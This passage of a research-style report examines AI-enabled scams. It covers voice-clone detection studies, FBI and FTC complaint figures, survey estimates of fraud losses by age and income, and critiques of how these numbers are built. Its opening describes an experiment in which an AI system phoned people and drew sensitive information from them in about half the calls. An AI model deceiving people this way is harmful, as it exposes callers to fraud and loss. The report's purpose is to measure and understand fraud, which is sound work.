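Automated phone calls cost more than chats but are still cheap. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an AI system phoned participants and got sensitive information from them in 124 of 240 calls. The researchers estimated that an attacker would pay 39 cents a call, or about 75 cents per success. The success rate was 77% among participants who had no warning about disclosing sensitive information and 33% among those well informed about the risks.

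A cloned voice also lets a scammer pose as a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and played short clips to 604 listeners. About half the listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be artificial. They accepted a clone as the real person about 80% of the time. The other listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They recognized 61% of the clones but also mistook 33% of the real voices for fakes.

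The largest study of this question is also one of the most recent. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. The players identified 71.2% of the fake voices, almost the same share as in a 2021 version of the game. For fakes made with commercial services, the figure was only 61.3%. Meanwhile, the share of real voices that players correctly accepted had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. People who doubt real voices this often may also hang up on a genuine call from their bank's fraud team. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices.)

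AI voices may be harder to detect in realistic scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had people and AI voices read the same openings of scam calls. The 22 listeners correctly identified whether a voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. But the clips came from just two human speakers and two AI voices, so the result may depend heavily on those particular voices.

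All these listeners were judging strangers' voices. According to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the real voice well, such as a partner or friend. That could protect some people from a caller who claims to be a grandson in trouble, although a frightened grandparent may not listen as carefully as a volunteer in an experiment. Diane had no such protection because "Daniel" was not a real person, so the voice only had to sound human.

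The evidence on age is mixed. Older players did worse in the 2021 listening game, a result that *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend in the new version, but they compared only people aged 18 to 49. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77, but the average age was 35, and few can have been over 60.

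Neither study compared listeners by income or education. The closest measure is computer skill, which Müller and Choong asked players to rate for themselves. Those who called themselves experts scored about four percentage points higher than everyone else.

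## How much real fraud can be traced to AI

In experiments, AI makes scams cheaper and sometimes more persuasive. Researchers need records of real fraud to learn how often criminals use AI and how much more they steal as a result.

### The FBI's first count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains the bureau's first count of complaints that mention AI. The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

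The mean loss was about $39,900 for complaints that mentioned AI and $20,700 for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from the type of scam. Investment fraud costs far more per victim than most online crime, and it made up 19% of the complaints that mentioned AI but 7% of all complaints. It accounted for $632 million of the $893 million lost in complaints that mentioned AI. Briefly's *FBI says cybercrime losses hit record $20.87B in 2025*, a news summary, instead took the totals as a sign that AI-driven scams are "significantly more profitable".

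A rough adjustment shows how much this matters. Across all complaints, the mean loss was $118,500 for investment fraud and $13,100 for everything else. If the AI complaints had matched those two averages exactly, their mean loss would still have been about $33,600. The larger share of investment fraud therefore explains about two-thirds of the gap. Within particular types of fraud, the comparison goes both ways:

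| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Their mean loss | Mean loss, all complaints of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Tech support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $27,200 | $24,600 |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to divert a payment. Only 135 complaints about this type of fraud mentioned AI, so a few very large thefts could account for the high mean loss.

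### How a complaint comes to count

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to AI. According to Shadow AI Watch, the bureau told The Register, a technology news site, that it relies on complainants' statements and the keywords they use. The count therefore depends on whether victims know that AI was used and choose to mention it.

Diane might describe a video advert, a friend called Daniel and a fake trading site in her complaint, but the FBI would count her case as AI-related only if she realized the scammers had used AI and said so. Someone who paid for a worthless "AI trading robot" would probably mention AI even if the scammers had used none. The FTC has taken action against companies that made false claims about how much customers could earn from their AI products. The FBI's figures do not separate scams carried out with AI from scams that only advertised it.

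The label also covers more than scams. It includes 1,764 complaints of extortion and 763 of harassment or stalking.

The FBI reports that investment fraud cost victims over $8 billion, with $632 million of that in complaints that mentioned AI, and infers that many victims do not realize AI was involved. That is plausible, but the gap would also exist if most investment scammers did not use AI. Better evidence comes from the insiders who described daily use of ChatGPT to Gressel and colleagues.

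Older adults filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of those that mentioned AI. Scammers may use AI less often against them, or older victims may be less likely to recognize or mention it.

### Why victims miss AI and also imagine it

In Gallup's survey, respondents reported AI or a deepfake in 12% of scams. With the margin of error, the figure could be from about 7% to 17%. Even the low end is about three times the FBI's 2.2%. One likely reason is that Gallup asked directly about AI, while people who complain to the FBI have to bring it up themselves. The FBI's total also includes many complaints about phishing messages that took no money, whereas Gallup counted only scams in which people lost money.

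Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. A victim has little chance of noticing that a chatbot translated a message or suggested a reply. In the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, nearly all the volunteers who did grow suspicious accepted the AI's explanations.

People also suspect AI where there is none. Listeners tested by Barrington and colleagues recognized 61% of cloned voices but mistook 33% of real voices for fakes. Suppose scammers make 1,000 calls and use a cloned voice in 50 of them. At the same rates, the people called would correctly identify about 31 clones and mistake about 314 human voices for AI. The example does not predict victims' answers, because most victims never take such a test and many would not think about AI at all. But it shows that 12% could be too high as well as too low.

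### Where the $6.3 billion comes from

*The Scam Economy* (2026), from the Consumer Federation of America, estimates the true cost of AI-enabled crime at $6.3 billion. The federation, an advocacy group, multiplied the FBI's $893 million by 7.1 to account for victims who don't report to law enforcement.

The federation used the same multiplier for every kind of crime, so the estimate adds no information about AI. It also doesn't correct for mislabelled complaints. The estimate would be too low by half if half the complainants whose scammers used AI failed to mention it, and too high if half the complaints that mentioned AI were about scams where AI was only the bait.

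*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, a 2026 press release from the Consumer Federation of America, describes AI-enabled fraud as having "added another $6.3 billion". But the FBI's overall total already includes the $893 million in AI-related losses, so the $6.3 billion is part of the federation's $148 billion, not in addition to it.

### Evidence from the scammers' side

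AI developers can see requests that victims never see, such as those for help with a scam network's internal operations. The Cambodian network that OpenAI banned in 2026 ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated police. Bîzgă (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*, reported for the security company Bitdefender that the network's members used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate conversations, write promotional material and help with internal operations.

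Other developers find similar misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams and fraud among seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An earlier Anthropic report (2025) covered a romance-scam bot, an AI-powered store for stolen card details and a service selling synthetic identities. These identities mix real and invented personal details, and criminals can use them to open accounts.

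These cases cannot show what share of scammers use AI. A developer sees only how its own service is used, and criminals may use several models in one operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. If scammers run a model on their own computers, no developer sees the conversations.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were mostly adding AI to their existing methods and had not built new operations around it. That suggests AI makes familiar scams cheaper to run. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its product as a minor addition to old crimes, but the interviews with scam workers support the same conclusion.

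Blockchain analysis could link scammers' use of AI to the amount of money they take. Most cryptocurrency transfers are public, so an analyst who has identified the digital wallets of scammers and AI tool sellers can see which scammers bought tools and compare their takings with those of other scammers. The firms that specialize in this work sell tracing services to banks, exchanges and police, so they benefit when crime looks more sophisticated.

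A more serious problem is that successful scammers may buy more tools. Suppose ten large scams take $3 million each and 90 small ones take $300,000 each. If only the large ones buy AI software, the average scam with AI will take ten times as much as the average scam without it, even if the software is useless. A fairer test would compare each scam's income before and after its first purchase with that of similar scams that bought nothing.

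### The rise began before ChatGPT

A scam can involve AI even if AI didn't cause the loss. Before chatbots, the worker posing as Daniel could have used translation software or asked a colleague with better English. AI caused all of Diane's loss only if the scam would have failed or never reached her without it, and caused part of it if she would have sent less without AI.

Annual totals are a first check on how much of the growth AI could have caused:

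| Year | Losses reported to the FTC | Losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2021 | over $6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2022 | nearly $9 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | over $10 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | over $12 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $15.9 billion | $20.9 billion |

The FTC figure for 2020 is calculated from the agency's statement that losses have risen by nearly 430% since then. The two columns overlap because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI.

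OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By then, the FTC's annual total of reported fraud losses was already about $6 billion higher than in 2020, and it has risen by about $7 billion since. Nearly half of the increase since 2020 therefore came too early for capable chatbots to have caused it. They probably caused much less than the other half, because whatever drove the earlier growth is unlikely to have stopped when ChatGPT appeared.

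Growth in reported fraud slowed in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and then picked up. The fastest percentage growth since then came in 2025 in the FTC's records but in 2024 in the FBI's, so even the timing of the acceleration is unclear.

The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI doesn't show how much AI has added to fraud either. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025, and losses in complaints that mentioned AI totaled $893 million, equal to 21% of that increase. But the FBI did not count such complaints in 2024, so nobody knows how much of the $893 million was an increase from the year before. The count also includes some losses that would have happened without AI and misses others that AI caused.

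The FTC attributes much of the long-term growth to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes a man named Simon who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings. His loss equals 1,600 losses at Gallup's median of $500. The economic models predict more losses of this size if AI allows each worker to court more people with savings, but other changes could have the same effect.

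### Cryptocurrency, instant payments and scam compounds

Cryptocurrency makes it cheaper to move stolen money, which chatbots hardly do. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half the total. Those losses rose by about $2 billion from 2024, nearly half of the increase in all reported losses. Of the $893 million in AI-related losses, $659 million also involved cryptocurrency.

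The FBI's figures for cryptocurrency investment fraud are consistent with scams reaching people who have less to lose. Complaints rose by 48% in 2025 but losses rose by only 25%, so the mean loss per complaint fell by about 16%. AI could have caused this by making it cheaper for scammers to talk to victims, but so could wider ownership of cryptocurrency, or more victims of small scams deciding to complain.

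Instant payments leave banks and victims less time to stop a transfer. In Gallup's survey, victims used payment apps in 42% of the cases where they sent the money themselves. But bank payments and cryptocurrency account for the largest losses in the FTC's records, so payment apps explain frequent small scams better than they explain the growth in six-figure losses.

The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to scam compounds, which supply the labour. A new compound can increase losses even if its workers don't use chatbots.

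These causes can also strengthen one another, which makes it hard to attribute losses to any one of them. Suppose scammers would steal $100 million a year without cryptocurrency or AI, $150 million with cryptocurrency alone, $120 million with AI alone, and $200 million with both. AI would then add $50 million to losses if scammers already had cryptocurrency but only $20 million if they didn't, and both figures would be correct measures of its effect.

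AI may also prevent some scams. OpenAI has said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more losses than it causes, because one scammer's request may produce a script for hundreds of targets, and a person checking a message may never have intended to pay.

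### Data that could separate the causes

One promising way to separate AI's effect from cryptocurrency's is to compare fraud losses across languages. AI translation should help scammers most in languages that few of their workers speak, while cryptocurrency works the same way in every language. If AI is an important cause, losses after 2022 should have risen faster in countries that speak those languages than in English-speaking countries with similar payment systems.

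Bans by AI developers could also help show how much fraud depends on AI. A developer that closes a scam network's accounts could share the date and the network's known wallets with independent researchers. They could then check whether the network's income fell compared with that of similar networks. A small drop would be hard to interpret, because the scammers might have switched to another model within hours.

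Computers seized from scam compounds could provide more direct evidence. Researchers could use chat logs from before and after a team adopted AI to check whether each worker handled more conversations, whether more targets paid and whether the typical payment changed. They would need to compare teams that adopted AI at different times, because changes in a single team could also come from a new payment method or a larger workforce.

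The FBI could improve its count of complaints involving AI by asking every complainant the same questions about AI, with separate answers for AI the scammer used and AI the scammer promised. Investigators could then examine the messages and recordings from a random sample of complaints, including those that never mention AI. Without this check, the count could rise next year simply because more victims have heard of deepfakes.

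## Complaint records: who reports losing money, by age

Complaint records are poor evidence about AI, but they are the largest source of evidence about victims' ages. In 2025, people aged 60 and over told the FTC they lost about $3 billion to fraud and told the FBI they lost $7.7 billion to online crime. These totals depend on who was scammed, how much they had to lose and how willing they were to complain.

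### How the FTC builds its database

The FTC stores complaints in a database called the Consumer Sentinel Network, which law enforcement agencies can search. People file some complaints directly with the FTC, online or by phone. Law enforcement agencies and other organizations pass on the rest, including some of the complaints made to the FBI.

The FTC reports to Congress each year on fraud against older adults. Rijo's *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (2026), published on the marketing news site PPC Land, covers the latest report. The FTC's complaint database, Sentinel, received more than 6.2 million complaints in 2025, over 3 million of them about fraud. Only about 46% of the fraud complaints gave the person's age. Of those, 469,597 (about 33%) came from people aged 60 and over, about 123,000 of whom said they had lost money. Their reported losses total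 $3 billion, which leaves out older victims who didn't give their age.

It probably also leaves out complaints that went to the FBI. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), the previous report in the series, excluded them from nearly all its figures on age because the FBI sorts people into different age bands.

Complaint totals also depend on how easy it is to complain. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) found that complaints rose by 28% when the FTC simplified its online form, mainly because more people who started the form finished it.

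### Fewer reports of losses, but larger ones

After adjusting for the size of each age group, the FTC found that older adults were 14% less likely than people aged 18 to 59 to report losing money in 2025. Almazora (2026), in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*, adds that 74% of older adults' fraud reports came from people who had spotted the scam and lost no money.

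The FTC offers two explanations for this pattern, which it also found in earlier years. Older people may be better at avoiding a loss when a scammer contacts them, or they may be more willing to report a scam that failed. The second would explain why older people file many reports without a loss, but not why they report losses at a lower rate.

When older people do report a loss, it is usually larger than a younger person's. In 2025, the median was about $900 for people aged 60 and over and $2,000 for those aged 80 and over, the highest of any age group. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, put the 2024 median at $1,000 for people in their seventies and about $417 for people in their twenties.

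The type of scam explains part of the difference. In 2025 older adults were more than four times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a tech support scam, in which the caller pretends to fix a computer. They were also about twice as likely to report losses from prize or lottery scams and 48% more likely to report losses from romance scams. Younger adults more often reported losses from online shopping, which tend to be small.

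Older adults lost $1.06 billion to investment scams in 2025, more than to any other type of scam and 42% more than the year before. Yet in the 2024 data, they were much less likely than younger adults to report losing money to an investment scam. Those who did report a loss had often lost a great deal.

### A few thousand very large losses

In 2025, 6,769 loss reports from older adults, or 6% of the total for that group, involved more than $100,000. These reports accounted for 70% of the money they reported losing. The mean loss in these reports was roughly $310,000, compared with less than $8,000 in the other 116,000 or so. Older adults were more than twice as likely as younger adults to report a six-figure loss.

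Large losses also account for most of the growth. Older adults' reported losses rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $3 billion in 2025, a fivefold increase, while the number of people reporting a loss rose by less than 80%. The FTC's figures up to 2024 show how much faster the large losses multiplied:

| Size of loss | Reports from older adults, 2020 | Reports from older adults, 2024 | Increase |
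|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | 39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | 183% |
| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | 351% |

The economic models predicted two effects of AI: more long scams against people with savings, and a wave of small scams. These records fit the first much better than the second. The median loss for older adults rose from $650 in 2023 to $900 in 2024 and then stayed there.

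However, that is weak evidence about AI, because older adults' losses were rising fast before ChatGPT, as were everyone else's, and had reached $1.6 billion in 2022. Novak (2026) points out in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans Over 60* that the FTC's latest report has no data on AI scams. Complaint records also miss most small losses.

### How scammers reach older people and take their money

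In 2025, older adults reported losing more money to scams that began on social media than to scams that began any other way. These losses came to $750 million, about 12 times the 2020 figure. Investment scams accounted for 56% of the total and romance scams for 23%.

Scams that began with a phone call took less money in total than those that began on social media, but the median loss was much higher, at $3,000 compared with $599. One reason is that social media carries many adverts for goods that never arrive. In 2024, 31% of older adults' reports of losing money through social media involved online shopping. Phone scammers more often posed as a business or a government agency.

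In 2024, people aged 80 and over reported far more losses, and far more money lost, to phone calls than to any other contact method. If automated calls with AI voices become common, this group could be more exposed than people in their sixties, who are easier to reach through social media.

Older adults reported losing $1.03 billion through bank transfers in 2025, more than through any other payment method. Cryptocurrency was second, at $603 million. Together, the two accounted for more than half of older adults' reported losses. Since 2020, their losses through bank transfers have grown more than tenfold and those through cryptocurrency more than 27-fold. Older victims most often reported paying by credit card, but the amounts were much smaller.

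If Diane complained to the FTC but left out her age, none of her $27,900 would appear in these figures.

People can lose even more to scams in which the caller claims that their savings are in danger. According to the FTC, older adults who lost over $100,000 to such impostors reported combined losses of $445 million in 2024, up from $55 million in 2020. Victims believe that moving their money will protect it, so they have reason to move all of it. In a later release, the FTC described these losses as "often limited only by their available funds".

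### The FBI's figures

The FBI publishes complaints and losses for every age group. Dividing one by the other gives the mean loss per complaint:

| Age | Complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Mean loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
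| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

The mean loss rises steadily with age, with no sudden jump at 60. Complainants in their fifties lost almost six times as much, on average, as those in their twenties. These means include complaints with no loss. The median would be much lower, because here too a small number of very large losses raises the mean. According to HousingWire, just over 12,400 older complainants lost more than $100,000 each.

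The FBI's total for older adults is more than twice the FTC's, partly because the FTC leaves FBI complaints out of its age figures. AARP notes that the FBI takes reports of internet-based crime, while the FTC covers consumer scams more broadly. Some people may have complained to both agencies, so adding the two totals could count some losses twice.

Press reports disagree about how much older adults' losses reported to the FBI grew. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives an increase of 37%, while HousingWire gives 59%. HSToday probably confused the increase with older adults' share of all losses reported to the FBI, which was also 37%.

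That share is too low, because about $4.2 billion of the losses came from complaints with no recorded age. People aged 60 and over accounted for 46% of the losses where the FBI knew the age.

Older people's 46% share of reported losses is smaller than their share of wealth. Novak cites figures showing that baby boomers, who are now about 62 to 80, hold 51% of American wealth, and that the generation above them holds another 11%. Together they own about 62%, so younger people reported losing more per dollar of wealth.

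Older people hold more wealth, so their total losses would be roughly this large if scammers took similar shares of what people have at every age. The totals therefore do not prove that older people are easier to fool. The losses are still no easier for older people to bear, because a few rich households own much of that wealth and retired people have less time to earn the money back.

### Estimating the losses that nobody reported

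The FTC also estimates that older adults actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, and between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. Each year's high estimate is about eight or nine times the low one because the FTC has almost no evidence on how many victims of large scams complain.

The calculation adjusts for underreporting by scaling up reported losses to account for victims who never complain. If 2% of losses reach the database, each reported dollar represents $50 of actual losses, and if 6.7% do, it represents about $15.

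In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020), FTC economist Devesh Raval used nine cases in which the FTC had taken action against a company and had records of the people affected. He looked for each of those people in Sentinel. In cases with an average loss below $1,000, 2.0% of the people affected had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. No case had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

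For 2024 the FTC began with $12.8 billion in reported losses from all ages, this time including the FBI complaints in Sentinel. It divided them by size, scaled up each part and worked out older adults' share. The table retraces those steps from the FTC's rounded figures:

| Size of loss | Reported, all ages | Older adults' share | Older adults' actual losses if 6.7% of the largest losses are reported | If all of the largest losses are reported |
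|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 22% | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 28% | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 and over | $11.8 billion | 43% | $75.7 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Total | $12.8 billion | | about $81 billion | $10.1 billion |

The two versions differ by about $71 billion, all of it from the third row, where the FTC assumes either that 6.7% of losses of $10,000 or more were reported or that all of them were. Only 13% of the people who reported a loss in 2024 lost that much, but they accounted for 93% of the money.

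The table can be reduced to one formula. If r is the share of losses of $10,000 or more that reach Sentinel, then:

older adults' actual losses in 2024 = $5.0 billion + $5.1 billion / r

If half of these losses are reported, the total is about $15 billion. If a fifth are, it is about $30 billion.

Neither of the FTC's assumptions is likely to be right. Some people who lose their savings tell nobody, so a 100% reporting rate is too high, and the FTC calls the resulting estimate very conservative. The 6.7% rate may be too low, because someone who has lost $200,000 has more reason to complain than someone who has lost $2,000. But it could also be too high, because the FTC uses complaints to find companies to investigate, so Raval's nine companies may have drawn more complaints per victim than most frauds do.

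Gallup's survey gives another estimate of r. Respondents said that 3% of scams costing less than $125 had reached a federal agency, compared with 20% of those costing $2,000 or more. If r is 20%, older adults lost about $30 billion in 2024. But the 20% figure is based on a small number of large losses, and it counts complaints to any federal agency, some of which may never reach Sentinel.

Older adults' estimated share of losses also depends on the choice of r. In the FTC's higher estimate, they account for 42% of all losses in 2024 ($81.5 billion of $195.9 billion). In the lower estimate, they account for 32% ($10.1 billion of $31.3 billion), because small and medium losses, which more often fall on younger people, make up more of the total.

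The top of the FTC's range rose by 47% between 2024 and 2025, while older adults' losses in its headline figure rose by only about 25%. If the FTC kept the same method, the difference is probably because the estimate includes some FBI complaints, and the losses older people reported to the FBI grew faster.

The Consumer Federation of America multiplied all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 by 7.1 to estimate a total of $148.2 billion across all ages. This assumes that about 14% of losses are reported, whatever their size. About $22 billion of the total comes from business email compromise, where the victim is often a company. The same multiplier would put older adults' losses at about $55 billion, near the middle of the FTC's range. Because this method uses one multiplier for every age group, it cannot show whether some groups report a smaller share of their losses than others.

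The FTC's upper estimate of older adults' losses is about four-fifths of the federation's total for all ages. At least one figure must be badly wrong unless younger people lose very little. Press reports that quote a single number from either source give a false sense of precision.

### Whose losses go unreported

Small losses are the least likely to be reported, so an agency that tracks only the total dollars reported could miss a large increase in them. Suppose 1,000 people lose $100 each and 100 people lose $5,000 each. At Gallup's reporting rates, federal agencies would hear from 30 of the first group and 20 of the second. If cheap AI scams then doubled the number of $100 losses, the number of victims would nearly double, from 1,100 to 2,100, but reported losses would rise by only 3%, from $103,000 to $106,000.

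Complaint rates also vary by type of fraud. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used FTC surveys and found that about 20% of people cheated by a debt-relief company complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles complaints about companies. Fewer than 1% of people who bought fraudulent weight-loss products did so.

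These gaps affect the comparison between old and young. Older victims tend to lose more, and people report large losses more often, so a higher share of older victims probably complain. Their many reports of failed scams also suggest that they complain readily. If so, younger adults are scammed more often than older adults by a wider margin than the 14% in the FTC's figures.

The oldest victims may be an exception. In 2024 someone else, such as an adult child or a carer, filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for all reports from that age group. Relatives may file a report only when the loss is large, and a victim who lives alone may have nobody to notice the loss.

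In Raval's nine cases, the FTC knew who the victims were, so Raval could compare the number of complaints from a community with the number of victims there. Communities with more Black residents filed significantly fewer complaints per victim in six of the nine cases, and communities with more Hispanic residents did so in five. One possible reason Raval gives is a general reluctance and embarrassment about reporting fraud, which participants described at FTC workshops.

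Without a list of victims, complaints can be measured per resident instead, and the same communities can then look quite different. Raval's *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (2019) used millions of complaints and found higher rates per resident in heavily Black communities than in others, and lower rates in heavily Hispanic ones. A community can complain more per resident but less per victim if its residents are victims more often, which may be true of the heavily Black communities.

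Complaint rates per head were also higher in communities with higher incomes, more education and older residents. Well-off people may be more likely to complain, and Anderson's finding that more educated victims complained more often gives some support for this. The higher rates therefore don't show that scammers prefer rich areas.

Income is much harder to study with these records than age. Neither the FTC nor the FBI breaks down its published losses by victims' income, so researchers have to use the average income of the community where a person lives. This method groups a widow on a small pension in a wealthy suburb with her high-income neighbors. The size of a loss doesn't show a victim's income either, because rich and poor people can lose the same $900. People with very little money can lose only small sums, and small losses are the least likely to be reported to a federal agency.

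## Victimization surveys: income, education, race and age

Victimization surveys can fill some of the gaps in complaint records, because they include people who told no agency and usually record respondents' income.

### The Gallup survey

Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults online or by post in January and February 2026, drawing them from a panel it recruits at random, mostly by phone. The key question was whether, during 2025, a scammer had tricked them or anyone in their household into losing money or giving access to a financial account. Gallup told respondents to leave out identity theft and fraudulent card charges unless someone had personally tricked them, so the answers mostly concern scams rather than unauthorized fraud.

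Besides the 6% who had personally lost money to a scam that year, another 4% lived with someone who had. Over their adult lives, 24% had lost money to a scam, including 10% who had done so more than once.

*Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Malek Ash, 2026) reports that in 2025, 7% of adults without a bachelor's degree had lost money to scams, compared with 4% of those with one. The rate was 9% for Hispanic adults, 8% for Black adults and 5% for White adults. It did not differ by age. Lower-income households had a higher rate than others, though Gallup describes the difference as slight.

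Gallup warns that these characteristics are poor predictors of who becomes a victim. Even among Hispanic adults, 91% lost nothing to a scam in 2025. The characteristics also overlap. People without a degree tend to earn less, for example, so the gap between 7% and 4% could reflect income as much as education.

The Stop Scams Alliance, a nonprofit, commissioned the survey, according to Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026). The funders include JPMorganChase, the American Bankers Association Foundation, Navy Federal Credit Union, AT&T, Match Group and Meta. Banks and social media companies have opposing interests over who should repay victims, so a bias towards either side is less likely. But all the funders could benefit if the public looks to the government for a solution, and a prominent finding is that 82% of adults think the government does too little.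 Gallup published the wording of its main questions and says the conclusions are its own.

### How Gallup arrived at $68 billion

Gallup asked each respondent about one scam only, the most costly one to hit the household in 2025, and how much money it took before any refund. The median loss of $500 and the mean of $5,578 cover all these scams. To estimate a national total for individuals, Gallup used only the respondents who were themselves the victim. Their mean loss was $4,371, which gives:

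5.8% × 267,241,508 adults × $4,371 = about $68 billion

Gallup's headline figure of 15.1 million victims implies a slightly higher loss of about $4,500 each, because 5.8% of adults is 15.5 million. Both losses are below $5,578 because the scams respondents reported for other household members cost more on average. People may hear about a relative's scam only when the loss is too big to hide.

The total depends heavily on a few large answers. Each respondent represents about 51,700 adults on average, so one person who lost $100,000 adds about $5.2 billion. Simon, the man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings, would have added about $41 billion if he had been in the sample. A survey can also miss such losses because they are rare. If 50,000 Americans lost that much in a year, a sample of this size would include about one of them, and could easily include none or two.

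Gallup puts the likely range at $33 billion to $114 billion. It notes that the total excludes second scams in the same year, scams against children, and any that respondents forgot or preferred not to mention.

Large answers caused the same problem in the survey behind the US Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), where one respondent claimed to have lost $5 million. The median loss to fraud that did not involve a credit card was $500, but the mean across all 672 answers was $23,100, according to a Federal Reserve appendix. The main report excludes the $5 million answer from its tables on the size of losses, and apparently also from its estimate of the national total, which is $100 billion before refunds and $56 billion after them. At $23,100 per victim, the total before refunds would have been roughly $300 billion.

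### What other surveys asked

The Federal Reserve asked 12,934 adults in October 2025 whether they had personally experienced "fraud or scams involving your money" in the past year. Respondents answered separately for credit card fraud and for any other type. The second category includes both scams and unauthorized fraud, such as the theft of a debit card number.

In the Pew Research Center report *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*, Gottfried, Park and Anderson (2025) asked 9,397 adults whether they had ever lost money because of an online scam or attack. Their definition included phone calls, texts and hacking. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 1,133 adults whether anyone had ever scammed them into giving away money by phone, by message or online.

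The broadest question comes from the Understanding America Study, a survey panel run by the University of Southern California. It covered any situation in the past year in which someone took or tried to take the respondent's money, without permission or through deception. Bera (2025) analyzed the answers of 3,812 respondents in *A Pervasive Threat*, a report for the Aspen Institute, a think tank, with funding from companies including JPMorganChase, Zelle and Amazon.

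| Survey | What counted | All adults | By income | By age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Lost money to a scam in 2025 | 6% | Slightly higher in lower-income households | No difference |
| Federal Reserve | Fraud in the past year, excluding credit cards | 8% | 10% under $50,000, 7% at $100,000 or more | 7% under 30, 9% at 60 and over |
| Federal Reserve | Credit card fraud in the past year | 16% | 13% under $50,000, 17% at $100,000 or more | 9% under 30, 22% at 60 and over |
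| Gottfried and colleagues | Ever lost money to an online scam or attack | 21% | 26% lower income, 15% upper income | 26% under 30, 15% at 65 and over |
| AP-NORC | Ever scammed into giving away money | 17% | Not published | Not published |
| Bera | Fraud, a scam or an attempt in the past year | 33% | Described as equal | Described as similar |

Gottfried and colleagues adjusted incomes for household size and local prices. For a household of three, lower income means less than about $49,400 a year and upper income means more than about $148,200.

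### Where the surveys disagree

Surveys disagree about income mostly because they define fraud differently. Richer people are more likely to have credit cards, so they experience more credit card fraud. When the Federal Reserve combined all types of fraud, the rate was 19% for people with incomes under $50,000 and 21% for those with $100,000 or more. When it excluded credit card fraud, the poorer group had the higher rate. Gottfried and colleagues also found that upper-income adults were more likely than lower-income adults to have had fraudulent charges on their cards (54% compared with 43%) but less likely to have put money into a fake online investment (4% compared with 11%).

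In Bera's chart, adults earning less than $25,000 and those earning over $100,000 each made up about 27% of victims. Bera writes that the two groups are equally likely to be victims, but equal shares mean equal rates only if the groups are the same size. In the Federal Reserve's sample, 19% of adults had incomes under $25,000 and 41% had $100,000 or more. If incomes in the Understanding America Study were similar, the poorer group's rate of victimization was about twice as high. Bera also found that people with incomes under $50,000 made up 45% of those who experienced fraud more than once in the year, compared with 38% of those who experienced it once.

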